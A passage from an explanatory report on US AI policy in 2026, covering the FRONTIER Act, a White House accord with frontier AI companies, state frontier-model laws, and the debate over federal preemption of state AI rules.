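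The White House stopped a Utah AI bill with a letter. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had proposed a bill much like SB 53, with an added duty to publish child protection plans for chatbots. A House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5. He plans to reintroduce the bill.

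In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the statement, federal regulation would preempt a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

#### The bills in Congress

In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard", but Congress would have to write the statute. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Within two weeks, 203 state legislators from 42 states had signed a letter opposing it.

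The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, is narrower. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These areas are the core of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and other states could not copy Illinois's compulsory audits. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and apply their general laws.

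Trahan changed her position after the election, and on 19 November she published an outline under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her new version would also expand incident reporting and add audit and disclosure rules for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. She had not released the full text by the end of November. If the bill does not pass before the present Congress ends in early January, it will lapse, and she would have to reintroduce it in the new House, which her party will control.

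### The White House accord

While Congress debated, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an agreement on 29 September 2026 that they called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies had agreed to police themselves. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it.

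Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, and unlike SB 53 it sets no penalties. It covers only the companies that signed it, whereas a statute covers every company that meets its definition. The accord's outside auditor resembles the one that Illinois will require from 2028, except that a signatory can drop the arrangement at any time.

Although the accord is voluntary, a company that advertised its compliance while ignoring it could face a legal claim like California's against OpenAI. The accord does not affect state laws. It was an easier kind of rule to accept for xAI, which had sued to stop Colorado's act.

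### Did the incidents change any laws?

Most of the frontier laws were passed before the public learned of the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, so public reaction to that incident did not drive them.

| Step | Date | Relation to the July attack |
|---|---|---|
| Newsom signs SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | Before |
| Hochul signs the amended RAISE Act | 27 March 2026 | Before |
| Obernolte and Trahan release their draft | 4 June 2026 | Before |
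| Pritzker signs Illinois's SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | Before |
| Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act | 23 July 2026 | Two days after OpenAI's announcement |
| Newsom signs SB 813 and AB 1405 | 9 September 2026 | After, but SB 813 dates from 2025 |
| Trahan outlines a stricter FRONTIER Act | 19 November 2026 | After |

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act took it from their earlier and broader draft, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, although it looks like a response to the attack. The attack's clearest effects so far are on proposals. Trahan's outline would widen incident reporting, where the attack exposed a weakness in SB 53. In November, House members from both parties also founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help Congress respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. These steps followed an election as well as the attack,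 so it is unclear how much the attack contributed.

Legislators have responded more visibly to other harms. Adam's Law followed a teenager's death, and within six months of the scandal over Grok's images, the EU banned AI tools that make sexual fakes. Both cases had victims whom the public could picture. The attack on Hugging Face was probably a more serious warning about the problem in Russell's book, but it injured nobody. Russell feared that only a disaster would persuade the industry to accept rules, but legislators may be harder to persuade than the industry when the risk is loss of control.

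### One national rule or many state laws

The CCIA, a tech trade group arguing for a single federal AI rule, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the CCIA's own assumptions, and most of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The number of bills also overstates the burden, since nearly nine in ten did not become law.

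Matt Schruers, who runs the CCIA, made a better argument at a debate in Washington on 1 December. Some state laws on online safety require companies to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal information needed to do so. Conflicts like this cost small firms the most, and some may stop offering a service in certain states. The argument is persuasive for consumer services but much weaker for frontier models, because the largest developers face nearly the same duties in California and New York and can all afford to comply with the stricter law where the two differ.

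Fiefia, who spoke against Schruers, argued that states act because Congress has not, and that federal legislators can learn from their experiments. He accepted that Washington should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but wanted states to keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. He objected to freezing state law for a fixed period, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A freeze enacted in 2025 would have prevented Illinois's compulsory audits, which supports his objection.

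A federal floor would allow that kind of improvement and still protect people in states with no law. Alan Butler of EPIC argued at the same debate for a similar federal law, one that matches the strongest state protections and overrides state rules only when a company cannot obey both. Companies would still face different rules in different states, which is what they want preemption to end. Courts would also have to decide which law is more protective, and that will not always be obvious. If a federal law required reports within 72 hours on a wide range of incidents, and a state required them within 24 hours on a narrower range, each would be stricter in one respect.
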